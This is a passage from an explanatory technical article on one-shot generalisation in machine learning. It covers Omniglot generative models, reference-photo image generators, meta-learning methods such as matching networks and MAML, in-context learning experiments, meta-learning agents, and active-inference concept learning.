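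In the hardest task, the network was given one character from a new alphabet and had to generate others in the same style. It apparently trained for this on pairs of characters from the same alphabet. One ICML reviewer thought the results looked very similar to characters the network generated without an example, and asked what they had in common with the character it had been given. Rezende and colleagues replied that the samples were indeed closer to those generated without an example, and that common features were only sometimes visible. The published paper makes the stronger claim that the network can pick up common features and use them. On this evidence, the network can redraw a character from one example, but it has not been shown to learn an alphabet's style from one.

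The researchers left a comparison of the network's drawings with people's for later work. Their evidence for the quality of the network's drawings is the samples printed in the paper.

### How much the attention window matters

Rezende and colleagues also compared several designs on Omniglot images of 52 by 52 pixels. These designs generated characters without being shown an example. The paper does not specify the split. The scores are upper bounds on the negative log-likelihood, so lower is better.

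| Design (80 steps) | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several attention windows, recurrent canvas | 120.6 | 134.1 | 13.5 |
| One window, additive canvas | 134.6 | 141.5 | 6.9 |
| One window, recurrent canvas | 141.6 | 144.5 | 2.9 |
| No movable window, recurrent canvas | 170.0 | 351.5 | 181.5 |

Without a movable window, the network connects its state directly to every pixel. It then has to learn a hook in the top left corner separately from the same hook in the middle, and it does very badly on new characters. It also did worse on single handwritten digits, but by much less, with a test score of 98.7 compared with 80.5 for the same design with a window (lower is better). The training set had 50,000 images of just ten digits, so the network had many more chances to see each shape in each position.

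The comparison may exaggerate the difference. One ICML reviewer called the 98.7 unreasonably poor, since a basic network of the same kind with no canvas easily scored below 88, and suspected that the researchers had not tuned each design. Rezende and colleagues replied that the missing window caused the poor score, but acknowledged that they had not explored the settings extensively. Even if better tuning closed much of the gap, the window would still be important built-in structure. It is much more general than a stroke, though, because faces and house numbers also contain shapes that move and change size.

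### One-shot inference without one-shot learning

Another reviewer objected to the phrase "one-shot" and wrote that "the task is neither one-shot nor unsupervised". The reviewer argued that this is ordinary supervised learning, because the network trains on pairs of inputs and correct outputs and is then given an input it has not seen before.

Rezende and colleagues conceded that, since the network does not learn from the examples at test time, they "could instead say zero-shot". That goes too far, at least on the usual definition, because the network gets an example of the new character and cannot redraw the character without it. The reviewer is right about the training, but "one-shot" refers only to examples of the new character.

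In the published paper, Rezende and colleagues concede that their models perform one-shot generalisation but not one-shot learning, which would require updating the model after each new input. In a network like theirs, that would mean changing the weights by gradient descent, which they do not do. The network instead performs one-shot inference. It can use a new image to fill in missing parts, draw further examples or make analogies, but it does not learn from the image, so seeing a hundred new alphabets would not make it any better prepared for another.

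Rezende and colleagues say that the models of Lake and colleagues, unlike their own network, can learn in this stronger sense. That is true only of the extension that stores strokes to invent characters in an alphabet's style. Both systems perform the central task, redrawing a character from one image, by inference.

### One latent variable for a whole set

The DeepMind network takes exactly one example, so it has no way to combine two drawings of the same character. Edwards and Storkey (2016), in *Towards a Neural Statistician*, treat the set of examples as the thing to be modelled. Their system infers a single latent variable $c$ for the whole set, as a statistician might summarise a sample by its mean and variance. Each image $x$ in the set $D$ also has its own latent variable $z$:

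$$p(D)=\int p(c)\prod_{x\in D}\left[\int p(x\mid z)\,p(z\mid c)\,dz\right]dc$$

All the images share $c$, so $c$ comes to represent what they have in common, such as the identity of the character. The variable $z$ represents how each drawing differs from the others. In the Omniglot version, $c$ has 512 dimensions and $z$ only 16, which leaves little room in $z$ for the character's identity.

To infer $c$, the system converts each image into a list of features, averages the lists, and passes the average through more layers to get a probability distribution over $c$. There can be any number of images, and their order doesn't matter. To make new examples, the system sets $c$ to its most likely value and samples $z$ repeatedly. The weights stay fixed throughout, so this too is inference. But if someone saves the value of $c$, the system can draw the character later without the original images.

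Edwards and Storkey trained their system with less information than class labels provide. The training data grouped images that belong together, but didn't identify what they show or whether two sets show the same thing. It consisted of sets of five drawings from 1,200 Omniglot characters, plus rotated and reflected versions. The system could then make new examples of held-out characters and of handwritten digits from MNIST, a separate dataset.

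Edwards and Storkey also trained a version of their model on frames from videos of faces. Given five frames of someone who was not in the training set, it produced new images with what they call a reasonable likeness. The five frames come from the same video, so they probably have similar lighting and backgrounds. This makes the test easier than recognising someone in photographs taken years apart.

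Used as a classifier, the system scored 93.2% on a 20-way test with one example of each character. Matching networks, a method designed for classification, scored 93.8%. With one example of each MNIST digit, the system got 78.6% right, compared with 72% for matching networks.

The Neural Statistician's Omniglot score depends heavily on the setup. In *Fast Adaptation in Generative Models with Generative Matching Networks*, Bartunov and Vetrov (2016) built their own version of the model and trained it on the original 30 alphabets with no rotated or distorted images. Its 20-way score was 63.1%, a fall of 30 percentage points for nominally the same method on the same task. They also used a different architecture, so the alphabets and the extra images may not account for the whole difference.

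Edwards and Storkey acknowledge that their method is "dataset hungry", meaning it needs many sets to train on. They add that it gains little from a large set of examples at test time unless it was trained on sets of a similar size.

### Choosing which examples to use

Averaging works best when all the examples are alike. If half of a set shows one character and half another, the average may describe neither. The Generative Matching Network, which Bartunov and Vetrov introduced in the same paper, replaces the plain average with a weighted one.

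To make an image, the network samples a latent variable $z$ and compares it with each example $x_i$. Neural networks $f$ and $g$ first convert $z$ and $x_i$ into lists of numbers of the same length, so that a dot product can measure how well they match:

$$a_i=\frac{\exp\left(f(z)\cdot g(x_i)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(f(z)\cdot g(x_j)\right)},\qquad r=\sum_i a_i\,\psi(x_i)$$

The weights $a_i$ add up to one. If three examples have match scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets 79% of the weight and the others get about 11% each. A third network, $\psi$, turns each example into a description, and the system generates its image from $z$ and the weighted description $r$. A different sample of $z$ may give more weight to other examples. The full version goes over the examples several times, so it can take the others into account when it compares each one.

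Bartunov and Vetrov also add a "pseudo-input", a learned stand-in for an example that lets the network draw characters before it is given any. They trained the system on sets of 20 images from one or two characters, and scored how well it predicted the next image from the earlier ones. For comparison, they built a simple one-example network similar to Rezende and colleagues' model. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on the 20 held-out alphabets when every example shows the same character. A similar network given no examples scored 89.1.

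| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 5 examples | 19 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple one-example network | 83.9 | – | – | – |
| Neural Statistician | 102 | 83.4 | 74.6 | 71.5 |
| Matching network | 83.3 | 78.9 | 70.1 | 45.8 |
| Matching network, no pseudo-input | 93.5 | 82.2 | 75.0 | 64.3 |

Showing the simple network one drawing of a character lowers its negative log-likelihood by 5.2, which makes another drawing of that character about 180 times as probable. With one example, the matching network does hardly any better than the simple network because it has almost nothing to choose between, but its advantage appears as it is given more. The Neural Statistician barely improves after ten examples, as Edwards and Storkey had warned, although the figures for it are less certain because its likelihood is hard to compute.

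The difference is even clearer when the examples come from two characters. After 19 examples, the matching network reaches 61.2 and the Neural Statistician reaches 79.0.

Without the pseudo-input, the matching network's drawings looked more like the examples, but its predictions were worse. Bartunov and Vetrov suggest that this version was slightly overfitting to the examples and relying less on what it had learned about characters in general. So drawings can look more faithful because the model captures less of how the character varies.

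These models were also poor classifiers. On the 20-way test with one example, the full matching network got 64.3% right, less than a version that averaged its examples (77.0%) and the simple one-example network (76.3%). The program model got 96.7% on the original version of the test. Neural generative models had matched some of the drawing abilities of Lake and colleagues' system, but with the same background alphabets they were much worse at recognising characters.

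### Image generators that work from a reference photo

Many people now use a descendant of this idea when they give an image generator a photograph of their dog and ask for a picture of the same dog on a beach. Most of these generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in stages, guided by a text prompt. The noise has much the same role as Rezende and colleagues' latent variables, because different noise gives a different picture.

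Early methods changed or added parameters in the model for each new subject. DreamBooth fine-tunes the whole image generator on a few photographs of the subject. To limit overfitting, it also trains the generator to preserve its ability to draw the subject's general category. Textual Inversion leaves the generator unchanged and learns a new vocabulary entry, a list of numbers that works like a word for the subject. Both are one-shot or few-shot learning, because the new or changed parameters let the model draw the subject later without the photographs. According to *SwiftPie* (2026), this kind of fine-tuning typically takes minutes per subject.

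Like the 2016 network, newer methods take the reference photograph as an input and leave the weights fixed. Some use an encoder to summarise the subject. Others, including the models described in *CRAFT* (2026), let the network attend to the text, the noisy image and small pieces of the reference photograph together. *CRAFT* reports that models with this design often attend to the right parts of the subject even before fine-tuning for the task.

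| Method | What changes for a new subject | What remains without the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | The network's weights | A network that can draw the subject |
| Textual Inversion | One new vocabulary entry | A "word" for the subject |
| Reference photograph as input | No learned parameters | Nothing, unless someone saves the photograph or its encoding |

The fixed-weight methods are faster, but *Zero-Shot Personalization of Objects via Textual Inversion* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically reproduces the subject more faithfully. One explanation, from *Decomposing Subject-Driven Image Generation via Intermediate Structural Prediction* (2026), is that many encoders compress the subject into a single list of features, which tends to average out fine patterns and lettering. *CopyCat* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap more to training data. Real pairs of photographs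 of the same subject are expensive to collect, so developers generate artificial pairs, which often get small details wrong.

Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy that is hard to classify. They add a small set of adjustable weights to an existing generator and train them for about three seconds, using one image as both the reference and the target. They then freeze the model, which handles every other subject by inference alone. The weights change after a single image, but the model learns almost nothing about that image, since other images worked about equally well. On DreamBench, a standard test, this raised the average similarity between one generator's images and the reference photographs from 0.754 to 0.800, while the match to the text prompt hardly changed (0.302 before and 0.300 after).

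Commercial systems now offer generation from a supplied example as an ordinary feature. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported that its new generator preserved the subjects of reference photographs better than its predecessor. Early testing in Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) also found a marked improvement for people and pets. Willison's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) shows a typical request, in which he sent the model a chart with a one-line instruction to add a raccoon scientist studying it. He got back the chart with the raccoon in front, without having to train anything. OpenAI's announcement does not explain the mechanism, but one would expect a model with fixed weights to work this way, from a single request.

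Drawing a particular dog is usually an easier generalisation than the strong Omniglot test, because the dog is a new member of a familiar category, while a letter from an unknown script belongs to a new one. A generator trained on an enormous number of pictures can already draw dogs from behind. The success of current generators therefore shows that conditioning on an example works well after vast background training, but it does not solve the problem that Rezende and colleagues had with 30 alphabets.

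### Telling a variation from a copy

Researchers usually score these generators by how closely the output resembles the reference photograph. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025) found that images could get almost perfect identity scores when the subject was pasted into a new scene in exactly the same pose. CopyCat's gains on DreamBench may reflect the same kind of copying, since its extra training consists of reproducing an image exactly.

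It is better to compare the output with a held-out picture of the same subject, much as Rezende and colleagues did in training. *AnyPhoto* (2026) does this for faces. To test directly for copying, it also measures whether each generated face is closer to the reference photograph or to the held-out one.

In *Beyond Copy-Paste*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to seven models that make videos from up to three reference images. In one test, they supplied part of an object seen from a new angle, and the model had to fill in the surfaces that had been hidden. In the other, they added noise to a real video of a product in use, such as a backpack being opened, and the model had to restore the video using ordinary product photographs. They scored the results against the real object or video.

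VACE-14B came first on the usual measure and Phantom-14B last, but Phantom-14B led on the new tests. Models with high scores on the usual measure tended to gain the most when the researchers put the correct answer among the reference images (a correlation of 0.91), which suggests that this measure mostly rewards copying. In 2,000 comparisons, people's preferences correlated strongly with the new scores (0.82 to 0.91) and hardly at all with the usual ones (0.14). These correlations are imprecise because only seven models were tested, but the contrast is large.

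Copying is sometimes the right response. Willison wanted his chart left as it was, and a request for the same dog in the same pose calls for a near copy. A good generator would copy where the reference already shows what is needed and infer the rest. Wang and colleagues found that none of the seven models adjusted the balance between copying and inferring to suit the task.

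## The case for training on many tasks

Rezende and colleagues trained their network on a single kind of problem, redrawing a character from an example. Other researchers argue that a network needs no built-in strokes, and perhaps no movable window either, if it practises on enough different small tasks. The network then learns to adapt to new tasks, much as it might learn to recognise faces. This approach is usually called meta-learning, or learning to learn.

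A task here is a small learning problem with its own examples and test questions. In a typical Omniglot task, the network gets one labelled drawing of each of five characters and has to label further drawings of them. The next task uses five different characters. Knowing a lot about any one character is useless in most tasks, so the network can only do well by making good use of the examples it gets.

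### Comparing new items with stored examples

Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced matching networks in 2016. A neural network $f$ turns each image into a list of numbers. The system compares the new image $x$ with every labelled example $x_i$, and the examples then vote on the label, with more similar ones getting more weight:

$$a_i=\frac{\exp\left(s(f(x),f(x_i))\right)}{\sum_j\exp\left(s(f(x),f(x_j))\right)},\qquad p(y=k\mid x)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}a_i$$

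Here $s$ measures similarity, and the probability of label $k$ is the total weight of the examples with that label. Bartunov and Vetrov later adapted this weighting for drawing.

Prototypical networks, which Jake Snell, Kevin Swersky and Richard Zemel introduced in 2017, average the examples of each category first. The average $c_k$ is the category's prototype, and the new image goes to the nearest one:

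$$c_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}f(x_i),\qquad p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(-\|f(x)-c_k\|^2\right)}{\sum_{k'}\exp\left(-\|f(x)-c_{k'}\|^2\right)}$$

Suppose $f$ reduces every drawing to two numbers. The system has two drawings each of characters A and B, and $f$ maps the new drawing to (2, 1). To keep the comparison simple, let the matching network also use negative squared distance as its measure of similarity.

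| Stored drawing | Squared distance from (2, 1) | Weight in the vote |
|---|---|---|
| A at (0, 0) | 5 | 0.01 |
| A at (2, 0) | 1 | 0.57 |
| B at (3, 2) | 2 | 0.21 |
| B at (3, 0) | 2 | 0.21 |

The matching network chooses A, with a probability of 0.58, because one drawing of A is very close to the new drawing. The prototypical network chooses B. Its prototypes are (1, 0) for A and (3, 1) for B, at squared distances of 2 and 1, which gives B a probability of 0.73. The unusual drawing of A at (0, 0) hardly affects the matching network's result, but it pulls A's average away from the new drawing. With one example per character, the prototype is just that example, so the two methods would give the same result.

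All the background knowledge is in $f$, which training adjusts until drawings of the same character have similar features. At test time the weights stay fixed and the system only stores the examples' features and labels. The quality of $f$ depends on how many characters it was trained on, which is why the prototypical network that Lake and colleagues retrained did much worse with fewer background alphabets.

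### A starting point for a few gradient steps

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine proposed in 2017, changes the model's weights at test time. It adapts to a new task by ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in whichever direction reduces the error. During training, it learns starting weights $\theta$ from which one or a few such steps are enough to adapt.

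For each training task $i$, the system takes a trial step on a few examples and measures its error on other examples from the same task. It then changes the starting weights to reduce the error after the step:

$$\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{examples}}(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}(\theta_i')$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the sizes of the two kinds of step.

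A model with a single weight illustrates how MAML differs from ordinary training. Suppose the error is $\theta^2$ on one task and $4(\theta-10)^2$ on another, and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1. Ordinary training on both tasks settles at $\theta=8$, where the total error is lowest, at 80. MAML settles at $\theta=2$, where the total is 260. But after one gradient step on each task separately, the total is 41.6 when starting from 8 and only 12.8 when starting from 2. The error on the second task is steep enough that one step removes most of it, so the best starting point is close to the first task's solution.

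MAML works with any model that learns by gradient descent, including one that controls an agent. It changes the model's weights, so it is one-shot or few-shot learning in the strict sense.

### Learning from examples in the input

In-context learning is one-shot or few-shot inference that doesn't change the network's weights or use a special comparison step. The examples and the new question go into the network's input as one sequence. Given "sea → mer, dog → chien, house →", a language model may continue with "maison". The network is usually a transformer, the design behind today's large language models. It lets each item in a sequence draw on the others through attention, a weighted average much like the vote in a matching network.

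One influential explanation, which Xie and colleagues put forward in 2021, is that the network performs Bayesian inference without anyone having programmed it to. On this reading, training gives the network a prior over the tasks in its training data. The examples $C$ in the input indicate which task $t$ is in play, and the network averages over the possibilities:

$$p(y\mid x,C)=\sum_t p(y\mid x,t)\,p(t\mid C)$$

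The child did the same with the meanings of "fep". Here too, a prior that covers only the training tasks gives any new task a probability of zero, which no number of examples can raise. Testing whether trained networks have this limitation is therefore a good way to find out how far the approach can go.

### Data that make a network use its context

Nobody designed the early large language models to learn from examples in a prompt. To find out where the ability came from, Chan, Santoro and colleagues built Omniglot data with some of the statistical properties of language (*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2022). One of these properties is burstiness, in which a word such as a rare surname is missing from most documents but may appear ten times in one.

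Each training sequence showed the transformer eight labelled drawings of characters and a ninth drawing whose label it had to predict. In bursty sequences, three of the eight labelled drawings showed the same character as the ninth, and another three showed a single distractor character. In the other sequences, the characters were chosen at random. Because every character kept the same label throughout training, the transformer could solve a bursty sequence either by looking back at the labelled drawings or by memorising the labels in its weights.

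Chan and colleagues then tested the two strategies separately. To test the use of context, they randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters held out of training and showed four drawings of each before the question. To test memory, they showed a character from training with no other drawing of it in the sequence.

The more bursty the training data, the better the transformer used its context and the worse it memorised. With 90% of sequences bursty, its use of context improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which the researchers reached by rotating and reflecting the drawings. It also improved when a character had several possible labels or its drawings varied more, and all of these changes make memorising harder.

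A good language model needs both to memorise common items and to use context for new ones. Another property of language, its skewed word frequencies, made this possible. Chan and colleagues made the character at frequency rank $r$ appear in proportion to $1/r^{\alpha}$. When all characters were equally common ($\alpha=0$), the transformer used context but memorised nothing. At $\alpha=1$, roughly the value for natural languages, it memorised the ten most common characters and still used context for new ones. With a stronger skew, it began to lose the ability to use context.

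The test is easier than the original Omniglot task because it has two candidates, not twenty, and provides four examples of each. The held-out characters may also have come from alphabets seen in training. But the transformer did almost as well on held-out characters as on ones it had trained on, which is hard to explain if it was only recalling training examples.

### How many tasks are enough

The Bayesian interpretation makes precise predictions for linear regression, where each task has a hidden list of slopes $w$ and the output is $y=w^\top x$ plus noise. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on $M$ such tasks and tested them on new ones. Each task had eight slopes drawn from a normal distribution, and the transformer saw up to 16 examples.

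If the transformer has only memorised the training tasks, the best it can do is average their slopes, giving more weight to tasks that fit the examples:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}},\qquad E_i=\sum_j\left(y_j-w_i^\top x_j\right)^2$$

If it has instead learned how to do regression, it should behave like ridge regression, the best method when the slopes could be anything from the bell curve:

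$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=\left(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}X^\top y$$

In both formulas $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. In the simplest case, each task has one slope, and the training tasks have slopes of −1 and 1. Suppose a new task has a slope of 2, and its first example is $x=1$, $y=2$. The memorising method estimates the slope as 1, the nearest training slope, however many examples follow. Ridge regression gives 1.6 after one example and 1.95 after ten identical ones.

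With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorising method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved steadily towards ridge regression. By giving it more data from the same tasks, Raventós and colleagues found a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, more data made the transformer more like the memorising method, but above it, more data made it more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower error on the training tasks. So above the threshold at least, the transformer did not have the limitation that the Bayesian reading implies.

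A smaller transformer stopped memorising at between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, so a network with more room to memorise seems to need a greater variety of tasks before it stops. Penalising large weights lowered this threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

Turnbull and Simon (2026) later argued, in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, that the number of tasks was a proxy for how closely the training tasks, as a group, resemble a bell curve. A small random sample of tasks is more lopsided and clumpy than a large one, and a network can exploit those irregularities to memorise the tasks. To separate the two factors, they trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks each time and changed only the shape of the collection. When the collection had the irregularities of an ordinary random sample, the transformer learned to handle new tasks and then began to memorise. When they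 removed the main irregularity, known as kurtosis, the transformer kept generalising to the end of training.

They also got a much simpler model, whose internal features stay fixed during training, to generalise almost perfectly from four carefully placed tasks with three slopes each. It showed no sign of memorising after a billion samples. The transformer design is evidently not essential for regression, which weakens another conclusion from 2022. Chan and colleagues had found that recurrent networks of the same size never learned from context, and concluded that the transformer design was essential.

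Turnbull and Simon's explanation is probably incomplete. Raventós and colleagues had also drawn slopes from a more sharply peaked distribution, and with enough tasks their transformer learned the best method for that distribution, which a network relying only on bell-curve statistics should not have been able to do.

### Whether the ability fades

Chan and colleagues noticed that some of their transformers used context early in training and memory later. Singh and colleagues studied this fading in 2023 and called it transience. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reproduced it in much smaller networks.

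When labels stay the same throughout training, a network can either learn them in its weights or read them from the context. The weights eventually store them all, and the context becomes redundant. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) contrasts this with its own main experiments, where every sequence had new categories. Training used 200,000 batches of 2,048 sequences, which gave about 410 million sets of categories, far too many to memorise.

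The ability to learn from context tends to fade on Omniglot, where memorising is possible. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) split Omniglot's characters into 20 common and 1,603 rare ones. The transformer at first used context for the rare characters, but did so less as the training data grew. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) also found fading on Omniglot, but when the task was to fit sine waves, the transformer memorised first and used context only later.

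Training on a greater variety of tasks delays the change and may prevent it. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments below the threshold, the best moment to stop training came later as the number of tasks $M$ grew, roughly in proportion to $M^{0.47}$, so four times as many tasks about doubled the time to reach it. Above the threshold, the ability was still improving after two million steps, four times the usual training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same pattern across several kinds of task. Models memorised immediately when variety was low, the ability faded when variety was moderate, and it often did not fade when variety was high.

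Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from $K$ Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. They found evidence of two thresholds in $K$. Below the first, $K_1^*$, the network learned to identify which training chain had produced a sequence, and failed on new chains. Above $K_1^*$, it learned to count which symbol follows which in the current sequence, a method that works for any chain. But with more training it switched to memorising, unless $K$ exceeded the second threshold, $K_2^*$. Between the two thresholds, the ability to handle new chains lasted for a time roughly proportional to $(K_2^*-K)^{-2}$, so halving the distance to $K_2^*$ made it last about four times as long.

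Gibson and colleagues trace the lower threshold to a race between two circuits in the network, one for counting and one for memorising. They trace the upper threshold to a limit on how many chains the network can store. Turnbull and Simon instead see generalising as a stage on the way to memorising. Their model first learns the average of the training tasks, then a simple rule that also works for new tasks, and finally the details that distinguish one training task from another. They expect it to memorise eventually, given unlimited data.

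Both accounts could be right, since a small transformer runs out of capacity and Turnbull and Simon's mathematical model does not. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) also finds a stable window that widens with the variety of tasks and then closes. None of these experiments shows how long the window would be for a large language model, whose training data nobody can neatly divide into tasks.

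### Agents that remember earlier attempts

An agent's problem is harder than a classifier's because an agent has to find its own examples. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen gets no labelled demonstration of which switch works the oven, so it has to try the switches and remember the results for its next attempt.

The standard method lets the agent make several attempts at the same task and keeps its memory between them. Its choice of action depends on its weights $\theta$ and on the history $h_t$, which includes its actions, observations and rewards from earlier attempts. During training, the weights change to raise the total reward $G$ over all $k$ attempts, averaged over many tasks $m$:

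$$a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t),\qquad \max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{m}\left[\sum_{e=1}^{k}G^{(e)}\right]$$

An agent that uses its first attempt for useful experiments can get more total reward than one that plays it safe every time, so training encourages exploration. At test time, the weights are fixed and only the agent's history grows.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) applied this method on a very large scale to train DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. The agent acted in simulated three-dimensional worlds with rules such as "if the yellow sphere comes near the black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears". Some rules were hidden, so the agent had to discover them by trying combinations. Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The agent's memory carried over between attempts at the same task but started empty for each new task.

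The agent trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. It improved with further attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. It kept improving over as many as 13 attempts, although it had never had more than six in training. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, but the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores.

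The DeepMind team changed one part of the system at a time to see which parts mattered. A plain recurrent network failed to adapt, but adding attention recovered most of the transformer's performance. Choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability worked much better than choosing them at random. Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on 200 million, and the difference was larger for the bigger network. The agents seem to have overfit even the pool of 200 million tasks.

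Later agents have learned from less experience, or from recordings of other programs learning. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) describes a small navigation agent that often went directly to a reward after finding it once, and took new shortcuts. Algorithm distillation trains a transformer to imitate complete records of another program learning by trial and error, so that the transformer learns to improve as that program did. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) adds a longer memory to this method, and its agent learned new grid-world tasks from scarce rewards without changing its weights.

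In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained one model on recordings of 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot hands, driving and building heating. They held back 46 tasks for testing. In the table, 0% is the score of random actions and 100% is the demonstrator's score. The model's input included 2,500 steps of expert demonstration.

| Domain | Score on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
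| Driving (MetaDrive) | 102% |
| Control problems (ControlGym) | 100% |
| Heating and cooling (SinerGym) | 92% |
| Energy use in cities (CityLearn) | 78% |

These are the four best domains. With no demonstrations, the model did about as well in eight of the ten domains but worse on two sets of robot manipulation tasks. Polubarov and colleagues take this as a sign that such models exploit information well but are still poor at exploring to get it.

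A transformer's history keeps growing as an agent runs, so memory becomes a practical problem over long periods. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) keeps recent events in full and repeatedly condenses the rest into a summary of fixed size. Its agents retained what they had learned for eight times as long as any run in training, using about 1% of the memory a full history would need.

Language models can also serve as the agent. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained the openly available Qwen3-14B on five games, including Wordle, Minesweeper and blackjack, with three attempts at each puzzle. On two tasks outside the five, mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind, it matched OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2.

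General language training is not always enough for this. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) had models play ten rounds of a game in which they guess a number between 1 and 1,000. The answer is always 137 or 793, but the player isn't told this. A player who notices can go from about nine guesses to one or two. Across LatentGym's games, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, sometimes failed to look for such patterns, or noticed one and did not use it reliably. Training a model on whole sequences of related games helped, including in types of game left out of training. The improvement carried over better when the model found out only whether it had succeeded, not what the right answer had been.

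### Is this only interpolation?

A sceptic might say that none of these systems handles anything new, because they were trained on so many tasks that they can solve every test by interpolating between the most similar ones.

Raventós and colleagues tested this for regression by blending pairs of training tasks to make new tasks halfway between them. With 32 training tasks, the transformer did no better on the new tasks than the memorising method. With 1,024 it did better but was still behind ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression, while the memorising method still did poorly. They also gave the memorising method a blurred version of each training task, with the best possible amount of blur, but the transformer still beat it.

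The number of tasks required is also too small for blending. Doubling the number of slopes from 8 to 16 and then to 32 only doubled the threshold each time, from roughly 16,000 tasks to 33,000 and then 66,000. The number of tasks needed to cover the space closely enough to blend neighbours would grow exponentially with the number of slopes.

So above the threshold, the network has learned a method rather than looking up neighbours. But the new tasks were all linear regression, with slopes from the same bell curve as the training tasks. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) extends this result with a proof for a simplified model and experiments on transformers. With varied enough training, the transformers could handle tasks from regions that had zero probability in the training distribution, though these tasks still belonged to the same mathematical family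 as the training tasks.

The objection is harder to dismiss for agents. In *VLRLA* (2026), a robot had to put a power adapter on either a green or a yellow plate, and could learn which was correct only from the reward. Its success rate rose after the first attempt, but its training included demonstrations with both plates, so it only had to choose between two things it could already do. Polubarov and colleagues' model has separate input and output layers for each group of tasks, and cannot attempt a wholly new domain. Lin and colleagues' test is more convincing for mazes than for Mastermind, because in Mastermind, as in Wordle, the player deduces a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. A language model's training text also very likely included descriptions of both games.

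The Adaptive Agent's failures support the same conclusion. One of the hand-designed tasks requires the player to use one object as a tool to move another, which almost never comes up in the training worlds. People could solve this task, but the agent could not, even after training on a pool of 25 billion tasks. The agent had learned a general way of experimenting within worlds like those it trained on. Tests such as ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles that each follow a different rule, require more than that, and some of the systems that do well on them also update their weights during the test.

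## The active-inference case: spare concept slots and model reduction

An agent trained on many tasks usually faces a new one with its weights fixed, so it can use only what it learned in training. An active-inference agent can instead extend its model and simplify it later. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have developed active inference since the mid-2000s as an account of how brains work.

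In *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning*, Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2020) applied active inference to concept learning. They gave a simulated agent some empty concept slots, showed it unfamiliar animals, and tested whether it filled the slots correctly. They report that the agent learned new animals from few examples, removed some of the concepts it did not need, and could generalise from a single exposure. The last claim is the most relevant to one-shot generalisation but has the weakest support.

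### The model inside the agent

In active inference, latent variables are usually called hidden states. For example, the hidden state might be which animal is present, and the observations might be its colour and size. In the simplest version, the possible states and observations form fixed lists, and four tables of numbers, called matrices, make up most of the generative model.

| Matrix | What it contains | In the animal simulations |
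|---|---|---|
| A | How likely each observation is in each state | A hawk is large, grey and winged |
| B | How states change over time, including through the agent's actions | The animal stays the same throughout a trial |
| C | Which observations the agent prefers | Naming the exact animal correctly is best, and a wrong answer is worst |
| D | How likely each state is at the start | All eight animals are equally likely |

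The agent infers the state by lowering variational free energy, the same bound on surprise that many neural generative models use. It learns by counting. Every state $s$ has a count $a_{os}$ for each observation $o$, and the counts determine the probabilities in A:

$$a_{os}\leftarrow a_{os}+q(s)\ \text{ for the observed } o,\qquad A_{os}=\frac{a_{os}}{\sum_{o'}a_{o's}}$$

Here $q(s)$ is the probability the agent gives to the state after seeing the observation. Suppose the agent's concept of a hawk has 8 counts for "large" and 2 for "small", so it expects a hawk to be large with probability 0.8. The agent then sees a large animal and is 60% sure that it is a hawk. The count for "large" rises to 8.6 and the probability to 0.81. With 8,000 and 2,000 counts, the same animal would have made almost no difference, so a concept changes more slowly as its counts grow.

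An active-inference agent can do one-shot learning in the strict sense, because the counts are part of its model and can change after a single observation. That change may be too small to be useful.

### Expected free energy

Variational free energy applies to observations the agent already has. To choose what to do next, the agent scores each plan $\pi$ by its expected free energy, and lower scores are better:

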